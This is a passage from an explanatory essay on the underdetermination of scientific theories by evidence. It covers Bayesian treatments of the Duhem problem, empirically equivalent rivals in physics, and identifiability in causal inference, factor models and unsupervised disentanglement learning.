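| false | false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The result eliminates the first case. The other three had a total probability of 0.46, and dividing each of their probabilities by 0.46 gives the last column. Of these three, the theory is true only in the second row, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.78. The auxiliary assumption is true only in the third, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.13.

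Dorling gives a shortcut that uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. We multiply the theory's prior odds by the prior probability that the auxiliary assumption is false, which gives the theory's new odds. Here the new odds are 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, which is a probability of 0.78. The theory therefore loses less probability when the auxiliary assumption is doubtful than when it is secure. If the scientist had given the theory a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption 0.9, the theory's probability would have fallen to 0.13.

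How we divide the blame also depends on how well rival theories explain the result. Dorling's own example is the Moon, which appeared to be speeding up over the centuries. Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, but Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction did not match the observations. The prediction assumed that tidal friction and other effects were not changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up this assumption.

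Dorling again uses priors of 0.9 and 0.6, but argues that most rivals to Newton's theory could not explain the Moon's motion either, unless something was affecting the Earth's rotation. He estimates that rivals that could explain it without such an effect had only 2% of the probability assigned to all rivals. The weight of the third row therefore falls from 0.06 to 0.06 × 0.02, or 0.0012. The probability of Newton's theory stays at almost 0.90, and that of the auxiliary assumption falls to 0.003.

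| Theory before | Auxiliary before | Share of rivals that explain the result | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | all | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | all | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | all | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the auxiliary assumption starts out more probable than the theory, but the failed prediction still counts mostly against the assumption. Giving up the theory would not help much, because nearly all its rivals have the same difficulty. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Rival theories had no trouble explaining why living standards rose, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory.

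One objection is that a historian can choose the numbers to justify whatever scientists did. Dorling replies that a wide range of priors gives the same verdict on the Moon. Even if the auxiliary assumption starts with a probability of 0.99, Newton's theory falls only to 0.75, while the assumption falls to about 0.17. But this reply depends on the 2% estimate. If all the rivals could explain the result, the same priors would reduce Newton's theory to 0.08. The estimate has to cover theories nobody has thought of, and it is much harder to check than a calculation about the Moon.

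### Do social values fill the gap?

Social interests might determine which belief scientists give up when evidence and logic do not. The philosopher Mary Hesse called it "only a short step" from underdetermination to social explanations of how scientists choose their criteria. Laudan objects that this step treats everything beyond deductive logic as social, and so ignores rules of evidence like the one in the dispute about the Earth's shape. He also argues that underdetermination concerns logical relations between statements, so it implies nothing about what causes a scientist to believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can accept a gap between evidence and belief without accepting that social or political interests fill it.

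The philosopher Helen Longino argues that social values help fill the gap between evidence and theory, and that science is more objective when people with different values can criticize one another's assumptions. She also doubts that we can separate these values from epistemic ones, which are supposed to help us find the truth. For example, a preference for consistency with accepted theories seems epistemic, but it helps keep women out of new theories if the accepted ones ignore them. Longino contrasts this preference with one for novelty, which some feminist philosophers defend partly on political grounds.

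*Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) examines a version of this argument that the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson applies to learning algorithms. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose clinical trials did not account for differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as standard made the problem simpler, but Johnson argues that this kind of simplicity already contains a social judgment. The example shows that a social assumption can pass for a neutral one, but it does not show that evidence could not have settled the matter, because trials comparing men with women could have exposed the mistake.

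Sterkenburg considers some arguments from underdetermination to social values "too quick", because designers of learning algorithms also have epistemic reasons for their choices. He distinguishes the reasons that motivate a choice from the reasons that justify it. A politician who owns nursing homes may vote for better care for the elderly to make money, but the vote is justified if existing care is inadequate. Similarly, a scientist may have a political motive for preferring a theory that the evidence supports.

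Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees with Johnson that designers cannot avoid social value judgments when they put their epistemic aims into practice. Johnson also argues for this conclusion from the consequences of mistakes. More errors are acceptable in a program that detects people if it switches on an office light than if it helps a car avoid pedestrians. Even if the data show that a shape is 95% likely to be a shadow, someone still has to decide whether 95% is enough for the car to keep going.

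## Can rival theories agree on every possible observation?

New evidence eventually ended the disputes over light and over Mercury's orbit. If two incompatible theories are empirically equivalent, no observation will ever end the dispute between them. The usual argument from such pairs, as Tulodziecki sets it out, assumes that every theory has an incompatible, empirically equivalent rival, and that only agreement with observation can give us a reason to believe one theory rather than another. If both premises are true, evidence never justifies believing a particular theory.

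*On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020) compares two definitions of empirical equivalence. Quine defines a theory's empirical content as the set of statements it implies about what we will observe under given observable conditions, and theories with the same content are equivalent. For van Fraassen, two theories are equivalent if every situation that either one allows has a counterpart in the other with the same observable part.

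### Newton's universe at rest and in motion

Newton believed in absolute space, in which every body is either truly at rest or truly moving. Van Fraassen adds to Newton's theory the claim that the solar system's centre of gravity moves through this space at a constant velocity v. Each value of v gives a different theory, and Newton himself chose zero.

The theories agree because adding the same velocity v to everything in the universe leaves distances and accelerations unchanged. After a time t, two bodies that started at positions x₁ and x₂ are at x₁ + vt and x₂ + vt, so the distance between them is still x₁ − x₂. Their accelerations are the same because v is constant. Newton's law of gravity depends only on masses and distances, and his laws of motion relate forces to accelerations, so every orbit and collision looks the same whatever v is.

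Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, replies that v is superfluous, since no prediction depends on it. Newton's reason for believing in absolute space was that acceleration has visible effects, such as water climbing the sides of a spinning bucket. But we can define absolute acceleration without absolute velocity. Suppose a car is at rest relative to a train moving at constant velocity, and five seconds later is moving at 10 metres per second relative to the train. Its average acceleration was 2 metres per second squared, however fast the train was going. A later version of the theory, set in neo-Newtonian spacetime, keeps this notion of acceleration and drops absolute velocity, so the rival values of v disappear.

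Earman (1993), in *Underdetermination, Realism, and Reason*, also found the example uninteresting, because all the versions agree about what space, time and motion are. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that there is no general guarantee that we can remove the disputed part of a theory and keep the rest.

### Gravity as a force or as curvature

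Earman preferred an example in which the rival theories describe gravity differently. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force on a body is proportional to its mass, and so is the force needed to accelerate it. The mass cancels, so all bodies at the same place fall with the same acceleration. We can therefore treat falling as a feature of spacetime instead of the effect of a force. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed such a theory. In it, no gravitational force acts on a planet, and the planet follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. The theory predicts exactly the same orbits as Newton's.

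Norton argues that these may be two versions of one theory. The version with forces contains an extra standard of unaccelerated motion, and in some cases nothing could reveal what that standard is. In a universe filled evenly with galaxies, for example, we can treat any galaxy as unaccelerated and the others as accelerating relative to it, and Newton's equations work equally well whichever we choose.

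Norton suspects every such example for a more general reason. To prove that two theories make the same predictions, we normally have to describe those predictions using each theory's own concepts. A proof short enough for a journal article will therefore have to match the concepts of one theory with those of the other. If something in one theory has no match, the theory can make the same predictions without it, and it may represent nothing physical. This argument shows only that the theories might be versions of one theory. Norton accepts that someone can insist on the difference, as the physicist Hendrik Lorentz did. Lorentz believed that light travels through an ether with its own state of rest, and that motion through it slows clocks and shortens rods. Einstein's special relativity gives the same predictions without the ether. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*,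 presents this pair as a counterexample to treating such theories as equivalent once we discount the parts that have no match.

Norton's argument also depends on the equivalence being exact. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) considers rival theories in physics whose predictions differ by too little to detect. For example, the particles of light may have no mass, or a mass too small to detect. A better instrument can rule out larger masses, but some smaller ones will always remain possible. These theories are not versions of one another, because they make different predictions.

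### Bohm's particles

In standard quantum mechanics, a particle usually has no definite position until someone measures it. The wave function, which gives the probability of each result, then "collapses" to match the result. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, the particle always has a position, the measurement reveals it, and the wave function never collapses. The two theories give the same probabilities in all ordinary circumstances.

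Bohm's theory and standard quantum mechanics with collapse are not strictly equivalent, because the uncollapsed part of the wave function in Bohm's theory has a minute chance of producing a visible effect. Bohm compared this chance to that of a kettle freezing when placed on a fire. Norton notes that the same comparison could once have been used to dismiss any test between the theory that heat is molecular motion and a theory that describes only temperature, pressure and similar quantities. Physicists did find tests between those two theories, using phenomena other than heated kettles.

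A defender of the standard theory can call Bohm's hidden positions superfluous, since the wave function already contains everything needed to predict the result. Norton takes no side on whether they are. The positions do have a larger role than Newton's absolute velocity, because they explain why a measurement finds the particle in one place.

### Universes that look the same from inside

Two people can also accept the same theory and disagree about the overall structure of spacetime. No signal travels faster than light, so an observer can receive information only from a limited region, called their past light cone. In 1977 David Malament conjectured that complete knowledge of this region would almost never reveal the structure of the whole, and J. B. Manchak proved it in 2009.

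Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, explains Manchak's theorem. A spacetime M is "weakly observationally indistinguishable" from another, M′, if for every point in M there is a point in M′ whose past has exactly the same geometry. By this theorem, every spacetime M has such an M′ with a different overall structure but all the same local properties, unless some point in M has the whole of M in its past. Local properties are those that depend only on the geometry in the immediate neighbourhood of each point.

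The proof builds M′ out of copies of M:

1. Choose a sequence of light cones that together cover M. Every point is then inside at least one of them, and so is everything in that point's past.
2. Take one copy of M for each light cone, and leave that cone untouched in its copy.
3. Cut slits in the copies outside the protected cones, and use further copies of M to connect each one to the next.

Manchak's construction is known as the clothesline because the result looks like washing on a line. Anyone in M has a past that also occurs in M′, and so can never rule out living in M′. But an observer in one of the connecting copies in M′ might see the effects of a slit and conclude that the universe is not M.

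Small changes to the construction remove other global properties. For example, deleting one point from a connecting copy can produce a universe in which the state of everything at one moment no longer determines the rest of history. Linford uses the method to ask whether the universe had a beginning. A beginning requires at least that the past is finite everywhere and that all observers can agree on which direction is the past. Every spacetime that meets these conditions is weakly indistinguishable from one that does not, so Linford recommends agnosticism.

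The obvious objection is that a clothesline spacetime should not be taken seriously. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) notes that it contains infinitely many holes. Norton's 2003 paper calls such examples highly contrived and argues that they show little about evidence in real science. But according to *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014), Norton later concluded that we are at a loss to justify our preference for the reasonable spacetimes.

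Linford agrees that clotheslines are implausible, but replies that they are only a convenient way to prove that partners exist. Each partner may be improbable without the whole collection being improbable. The known laws of physics also do little to rule out the partners, because most of these laws are local and the partners can obey them too. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to infer the shape of the universe from its laws. A low prior for the whole collection may still be correct, but it needs some other justification. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) points out that cosmologists have more pressing cases of underdetermination, since their current disputes do not concern global structure.

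### Recipes for a rival to any theory

A few examples from physics cannot show that *every* theory has an empirically equivalent rival. The philosopher André Kukla argued that showing that would require a recipe that works on any theory, and *Does every theory have empirically equivalent rivals?* (Kukla, 1996) discusses several candidates. Here they are applied to the theory that moving electrons carry the current in a wire.

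| Recipe | Resulting rival |
|---|---|
| Keep the observable consequences and deny the theory | Lamps and meters behave as if there were electrons, but there are none |
| Change what happens when nobody is observing | Electrons carry the current during observations, and something else does at other times |
| Add a deceiver | Powerful beings manipulate our experience so that there seem to be electrons |

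All three rivals are logically incompatible with the original theory, and no observation could refute them without refuting it too. According to Dudău's summary in *Algorithmic rivals*, Kukla defends them by arguing that they are either true or false and fit all the data, so anyone who ignores them must give a reason. Dudău thinks there are decisive reasons to ignore them.

In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that these recipes merely exchange underdetermination for older philosophical puzzles. A deceiver could equally be faking the table in front of us, as Descartes observed in 1640, so the third rival poses no special problem for belief in electrons. Recipes that start from a particular theory, like van Fraassen's use of Newton, add a claim that doesn't affect its predictions, and we can avoid the problem by taking no view on that claim. Tulodziecki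 describes the result as a trade-off, because a recipe general enough to guarantee a rival threatens all knowledge, while rivals that threaten science in particular are not guaranteed to exist.

Norton adds that the first recipe relies on the theory it contradicts. We need the theory of electrons to predict what the lamps and meters will do, and we then form the rival by adding that electrons don't exist. Norton compares this to a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with fossils already in the ground. The fossils seem to be evidence for an ancient Earth, and nothing about them favors 4004 BC over another recent date, such as 8008 BC.

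That is a good reason to reject the young Earth, but a Bayesian can only express it as a very low prior. A young-Earth theory that specifies every fossil exactly as we find it gives those fossils a probability of one, at least as high as standard geology gives them. There are countless possible dates and arrangements of fossils, so no particular combination can start with much probability unless something singles it out.

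### Laudan and Leplin's two arguments

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises of the argument from equivalence in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). They answered the claim that every theory has an equivalent rival by arguing that equivalence is never guaranteed to last. What counts as observable changes as instruments improve. Theories also need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, as Duhem showed, and scientists keep adding and discarding these assumptions. Two theories that agree today may therefore disagree once we have a new telescope or learn a new fact. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes a possible case, in which the classic tests of Einstein's theory could not distinguish between rival theories but modern ones conceivably could.

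Defenders of underdetermination have two answers. They can compare complete systems of belief instead of single theories, so that the auxiliary assumptions are already included. Or they can accept that particular theories stop being observationally equivalent, but argue that belief in a theory is still unjustified if it always has an equivalent rival, even if not always the same one. The second answer needs evidence that new rivals will keep appearing, and a few examples from physics do not provide it.

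Laudan and Leplin's other argument is that theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. A theory's prediction can come true without supporting the theory. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) retells an example in which someone claims that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. A thousand boys read it for nine years from the age of seven, and all reach puberty by sixteen. The result matches the prediction but doesn't support the claim, because we would expect boys to reach puberty by that age anyway.

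Evidence can also support a claim that does not predict it. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate of every region has changed, and that the magnetism in old rocks now points in a different direction from the magnetism in younger ones. Finding this magnetic pattern supports the theory, and so indirectly supports the claim about climate, even though that claim does not predict the pattern.

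We can check this with invented numbers. Suppose drift has a prior probability of 0.2 and guarantees both effects. If drift is false, each effect has probability 0.3, independently of the other. The changes of climate then have probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and so does the magnetic pattern. Both occur together with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.272. Finding the pattern therefore raises the probability of the changes of climate from 0.44 to 0.272/0.44, or about 0.62.

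The philosopher Samir Okasha objected that the argument combines two incompatible principles: that evidence for a consequence of a theory supports the theory, and that evidence for a theory supports its other consequences. If both always held, anything would support anything. For example, green emeralds support "emeralds are green", which follows from "emeralds are green and the Moon is made of cheese". They would therefore support the longer claim, and so also the claim that the Moon is made of cheese. The calculation about drift avoids this problem because, under probability theory, evidence for one consequence supports another only when the two are linked, as drift links magnetism and climate.

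One of two empirically equivalent theories can gain support from its connection to a wider theory that succeeds elsewhere. Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, argues that evidence can decide between Einstein and Lorentz although their predictions agree. But Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, use the same pair to show the limits of this kind of argument, which identifies tools that may break a tie but doesn't prove that they always will. Connections to other theories can make the evidence more probable on one theory than on its rival. These tools seem to stop working when two complete systems assign the same probability to every possible observation, because under Bayes' rule the systems then keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the prior, as with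 the four baskets.

### Earman, Norton and the nature of induction

Earman thought Laudan and Leplin had dismissed the problem too quickly, because nobody can judge how serious it is without saying which method of induction is in use. Using a Bayesian method, Earman showed that the convergence Bayesians rely on can fail when a hypothesis uses a richer vocabulary than the evidence, such as a hypothesis about electrons when the evidence concerns only lamps and meters. This result doesn't require general scepticism about induction. Earman also suggested that, given curved Newtonian gravity and Malament's universes, perhaps only a lack of imagination keeps us from finding similar cases everywhere. *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability* (Douven and Horsten, 1998) criticizes Earman's conclusions and proposes a modified framework.

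Most philosophers were not persuaded that cases of rival theories agreeing on every possible observation are widespread. The convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, which may not be typical of science. Philip Kitcher replied, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious".

Norton mainly objects that the general thesis assumes a poor account of induction, in which evidence equally supports every theory that entails it. Green emeralds would then support the claim about emeralds and cheese as strongly as the claim about emeralds alone. Serious accounts require more. In some, a hypothesis gains support only if the evidence would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. A randomized drug trial meets this requirement because chance decides who gets the drug. The groups therefore differ systematically only in their treatment,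 and a large difference in recovery would be very unlikely if the drug did nothing.

In other cases scientists can deduce a hypothesis from the data together with background assumptions that have independent support. In Norton's example from the 1910s, measurements of heat radiation forced physicists to accept that energy changes in jumps. In Mitchell's notation, the background assumptions belong to B and the measurements are D.

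Norton concludes that most accounts of induction leave open whether evidence determines theory, which defeats any argument that evidence can never do so. We still need an inductive bias, because the drug trial excludes only the rivals that a doctor would consider. Kukla's second recipe for rival theories yields the hypothesis that the drug works whenever somebody is observing and at no other time, and the trial's results fit that hypothesis perfectly.

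### Theories nobody has thought of

Stanford agrees that nobody has shown that all theories have empirically equivalent rivals, but thinks science faces a serious problem even without such rivals. A rival that later evidence could eliminate still undermines belief today if present evidence supports it equally well. If there is probably such a rival whenever we decide whether to believe a theory, the underdetermination is transient in each case but keeps recurring. Stanford argues that history shows scientists repeatedly failing to think of these rivals.

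Stanford takes one of his examples from the history of mechanics. Aristotle's followers held that a moving object needs something to keep it moving, and a cart does stop when the horse stops pulling. The same observation fits the later idea that objects keep moving unless something such as friction slows them. René Descartes explained the orbits of the planets by whirlpools of fine matter that carried them around the Sun. The orbits also fit an attraction acting across empty space, which Newton proposed later in the seventeenth century.

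General relativity predicts almost the same planetary motions as Newton's theory, and the discrepancy between Mercury's observed motion and Newton's predictions, which later favoured Einstein's theory, was unknown until 1859. The astronomical evidence of 1800 therefore fitted both theories. But nobody in 1800 could have compared them, because general relativity uses a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann introduced only in 1854, so even an astronomer who chose the best of all the available theories would have missed it.

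Stanford thinks such episodes are typical of almost every field, so present theories probably have unconceived rivals too. His argument avoids Kitcher's demand for an actual rival, because he claims that good rivals exist before anyone can produce them. It also gives historical support to Mill's suspicion about inconceivable hypotheses.

One objection is that later theories keep much of what came before. Newton's equations are still excellent approximations for planets, so someone in 1800 who believed they were approximately true was right. But that person was wrong about what gravity is, and the dispute is about claims of that kind. To use this objection to defend present theories, a realist would have to identify which of their parts will survive before knowing what replaces them.

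Another objection is that the past is a poor guide because science now has far more researchers and much better instruments. This may well make unconceived rivals rarer, but astronomers in 1800 could have said the same about their predecessors. A better objection is that a single failure rate for all of science would be misleading. Fundamental mechanics has changed radically several times, whereas nobody has overturned the discovery that blood circulates, so the induction is stronger for fundamental physics than for anatomy. Stanford concedes that history provides only fallible evidence.

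### What realists and constructive empiricists conclude

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are approximately true, including what they say about unobservable things, because they think this best explains why the theories succeed. Many reject the premise that only agreement with observation counts when choosing between theories. For example, Alai (2019) argues in *The Underdetermination of Theories and Scientific Realism* that we can choose between empirically equivalent theories by their theoretical virtues, such as explanatory power. Tulodziecki doubts that this settles many real disputes, because serious rivals usually all have such virtues. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* defends a different reply from structural realists, who believe only what theories say about the structure of the world. On this view, two empirically equivalent theories are cognitively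 indistinguishable, so there is no choice to make.

Van Fraassen's alternative is constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only for empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true. Constructive empiricists can use Newton's theory without deciding whether the universe is moving, and quantum mechanics without deciding whether particles have hidden positions. Empirically equivalent theories are either all adequate or all inadequate, so the choice between them does not matter for this aim.

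Critics reply, much as Psillos did to Earman, that empirical adequacy also goes beyond the data, because it covers future observations. Van Fraassen accepts that believing a theory to be empirically adequate is risky too, but he sees no reason to take the larger risk of believing it true when we can make full use of the theory without doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of science disagree and see no reason to believe as little as possible when the evidence entitles us to believe more.

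## What can data identify in principle?

There are few convincing examples of physical theories that make the same predictions about every possible observation. But statistical models often make the same predictions about every observation of a particular kind, and this is usually easy to prove.

Suppose a bathroom scale adds a fixed error of e kilograms to a person's true weight, w, along with a small random fluctuation that averages to zero. The readings cluster around 72 in exactly the same way whether w is 70 and e is 2 or w is 71 and e is 1, so no number of readings can distinguish the two possibilities.

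A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of observable data. Let θ stand for the unknown quantities in a model, and P(D | θ) for the probability of data D when they have the value θ. Then θ is identifiable if the following holds for any two values θ and θ′ that the learner allows:

If P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible D, then θ = θ′

The pair (w, e) fails this test because (70, 2) and (71, 1) give the same distribution of readings, but the sum w + e passes.

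When the economist Tjalling Koopmans defined identifiability in 1949, he supposed that the investigator already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations (quoted in Manski, 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). Any remaining uncertainty is therefore not due to a shortage of data. If the scale's fluctuation has a standard deviation of half a kilogram, the average of 25 readings typically misses w + e by about 0.1 kilograms, and the average of 2,500 readings by about 0.01. But the extra readings don't show how much of the sum is weight and how much is error. Weighing an object known to be exactly 20 kilograms would help more, since its average reading would reveal e.

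The rival curves through three points are a different problem, which arises because a learner only ever has finitely many points. Observing y at every value of x would single out one curve.

### Cause and effect

We can add invented numbers to the earlier example of violent video games and aggression. Suppose that half of all children play the games, and that 80% of the players and 20% of the other children are aggressive. Let X be 1 for children who play and 0 for the rest, and let Y be 1 for aggressive children and 0 for the rest.

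| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If games cause aggression, the top left number is the share who play times the share of players who become aggressive, 0.5 × 0.8. But half of all children are aggressive, and 80% of those play. If aggression causes children to play, the calculation is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 again, and the other three numbers match too. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that we can always split a joint distribution in both ways:

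P(X) P(Y | X) = P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

A hidden common cause can produce the same table. Suppose half of the children suffer neglect at home. Of the neglected children, 90% play the games and 87.5% are aggressive. Of the others, 10% play and 12.5% are aggressive. If neglect is the only link between games and aggression, the share of children who both play and are aggressive is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4.

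The three models predict different effects of interventions. do(X = 1) means that someone sets X to 1 regardless of what would normally determine it, for example by choosing children at random and making them play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, we can represent this by deleting every arrow that points to X and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

| Model | Share with Y = 1 among those seen to have X = 1 | Share with Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Share with X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
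|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Neglect causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Making children play would show whether the first model is right. To distinguish the second from the third, we would have to intervene on aggression. Experiments can therefore identify the direction of causation, but observation cannot, however many children we observe.

### Three variables

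A third variable can reveal some causal directions without an experiment. Suppose there is an arrow between X and Y and another between Y and Z, but none between X and Z.

| Arrows | X and Z overall | X and Z among cases with the same Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

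For example, suppose that rain makes a road wet and a wet road slows the traffic. Slow traffic is then more common on rainy days, but among days when the road is equally wet, knowing whether it rained does not help predict the traffic. The first three graphs all imply this pattern. They form a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply exactly the same independences.

In the fourth graph, Y is a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently, and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads. Once the bell has rung, the second coin has a 2/3 chance of being heads, but if we also learn that the first is tails, the second must be heads. The coins are independent overall but dependent given that the bell rang. None of the other graphs produces this pattern, so observations alone can reveal a collider.

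Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, studied when two causal graphs are equivalent in general. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states their theorem, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders in which no arrow joins the two causes.

To infer a collider from data, we also have to assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the arrangement of the arrows. This assumption can fail if two effects cancel. Suppose exercise lowers people's weight directly but also makes them eat more, which raises their weight by exactly the same amount. Exercise and weight are then independent overall, but among people who eat the same amount, those who exercise more weigh less. A learner who assumes faithfulness would wrongly conclude that eating is a collider,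 with exercise and weight as its causes.

According to the encyclopedia, effects in linear models cancel exactly for only a vanishingly small share of possible effect sizes. This is a good reason to expect faithfulness when nothing coordinates the effects. But a thermostat does coordinate them, by turning up the heating just enough to cancel the effect of cold weather on a room's temperature. The encyclopedia describes faithfulness as a methodological principle rather than part of what causation means, so faithfulness is an inductive bias.

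We also have to assume that there are no hidden causes. If one hidden variable affects both X and Y, and another affects both Y and Z, then X and Z are independent overall and dependent among cases with the same Y, even though neither X nor Z affects Y. The pattern is still evidence against Y causing X or Z.

Psychologists often ask how much of X's effect on an outcome Y passes through a third variable, M. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, show that reversing the arrow between M and Y can greatly change the size of the indirect effect. In this example, the correlation is 0.10 between X and M, 0.74 between X and Y, and 0.47 between M and Y. If M affects Y, the indirect effect of X on Y through M is only 0.04. If Y affects M instead, the indirect effect of X on M through Y is 0.65. The two models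 fit the correlations equally well, and the larger indirect effect in the second is not evidence that it is true.

When every pair of three variables is connected, six graphs fit the correlations if there are no hidden causes, and 109 fit if there may be some. Randomizing one of the variables eliminates 104 of the 109, because nothing else can then influence it. Cintron and Thoemmes apply this to an experiment in which participants read about a randomly chosen type of protest, then rated how constructively disruptive it was and how far they supported concessions. In all five remaining graphs, the type of protest affects both answers. The graphs differ in whether seeing a protest as constructive increases support for concessions, whether the influence runs the other way, and whether something else affects both.

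An assumption about the form of a causal relationship can sometimes reveal its direction from just two variables. Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and Y = X + U, where U has the same distribution and is independent of X. In the reverse model, X would be a multiple of Y plus independent noise. But when Y is 2, X must be 1, and when Y is 0, X can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The noise would have to depend on Y, so the reverse model fails. The encyclopedia describes a general theorem of this kind for linear models with independent, non-Gaussian noise. If X and U both follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution instead, the reverse model fits as well.

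### Hidden factors

Scientists often explain many measurements by a few hidden factors, such as the abilities behind a set of test scores. Suppose a student's verbal score is z₁ plus some noise and their mathematical score is z₂ plus some noise. The factors z₁ and z₂ are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

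The variables u and v are also independent, with the same normal distributions. The verbal score is (u − v)/√2 plus noise, and the mathematical score is (u + v)/√2 plus noise. In the first model, each test measures a separate ability. In the second, a general ability u raises both scores, while a leaning towards mathematics, v, raises the mathematical score and lowers the verbal one. The scores have exactly the same distribution in both models.

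Replacing z₁ and z₂ with u and v rotates the axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work too. In general, if the measurements are x = Bz + ε, where B is a matrix of weights and ε is noise, then for any rotation P we can replace B with BP and z with Pᵀz. The two rotations cancel in the product, and rotating independent Gaussian factors of equal variance doesn't change their distribution.

The problem disappears if the factors are not Gaussian and the mixing is linear. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, so that the possible pairs fill a square. If u has its largest value, √2, then z₁ and z₂ must both be 1, which makes v 0. So u and v are no longer independent, and a learner that requires independent factors can reject the rotation. Moran and Aragam describe the general result that independent non-Gaussian factors can be identified up to their order and scale when the measurements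 are a noiseless linear mixture of them.

Nonlinear mixing brings the problem back, even for uniform factors. Pixels in a photograph, for example, do not depend linearly on the position of an object. We can construct rival factors in three steps:

1. Stretch each factor so that it has a normal distribution.
2. Rotate the factors by 45 degrees, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
3. Squeeze each rotated factor so that it has a uniform distribution again.

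The new factors are independent and uniform, like the old ones, but each depends on both old factors. If m is the three steps combined and f is the original mixing function, then f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z))), so the new factors m(z) produce exactly the same pictures when the mixing function first undoes m and then applies f. A learner that allows only linear mixing could reject this new mixing function, but one that allows any nonlinear mixing cannot.

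### The disentanglement theorem

In the 2010s many machine-learning researchers tried to train neural networks to find the factors behind images, such as an object's size or colour, without using labels. They wanted "disentangled" representations, in which each number depends on just one factor.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general without inductive biases. If z consists of at least two independent factors and has a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but changing any one factor in z changes every factor in f(z). A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and both sets of factors can produce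 the same distribution of images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

The theorem covers arbitrary data sets, so it doesn't show whether the biases of existing methods suit real images. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, such as toy shapes and cars. Each method added a penalty to its training objective to encourage disentanglement. The team tried six strengths of this penalty and 50 random seeds, which set the random choices made during training.

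On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A researcher without labels had no reliable way to pick out the good models. Settings that had scored well on one data set and measure matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time when the team tried them on another data set and measure. These results concern methods and small images from before 2019, so they are weak evidence about what a modern network learns. The theorem doesn't depend on the method, so later researchers have looked for additional information that would make the factors identifiable.

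### What restores identifiability

Data from a second environment can eliminate the rotated factors even when everything is Gaussian. Suppose students at another school take the same tests, but their verbal ability has a variance of 4 instead of 1. The covariance of u and v is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0 at the first school and −1.5 at the second. A learner that requires the factors to be independent at both schools can therefore reject u and v. But if both abilities had a variance of 4 at the second school, the covariance there would still be 0 and its data would not help.

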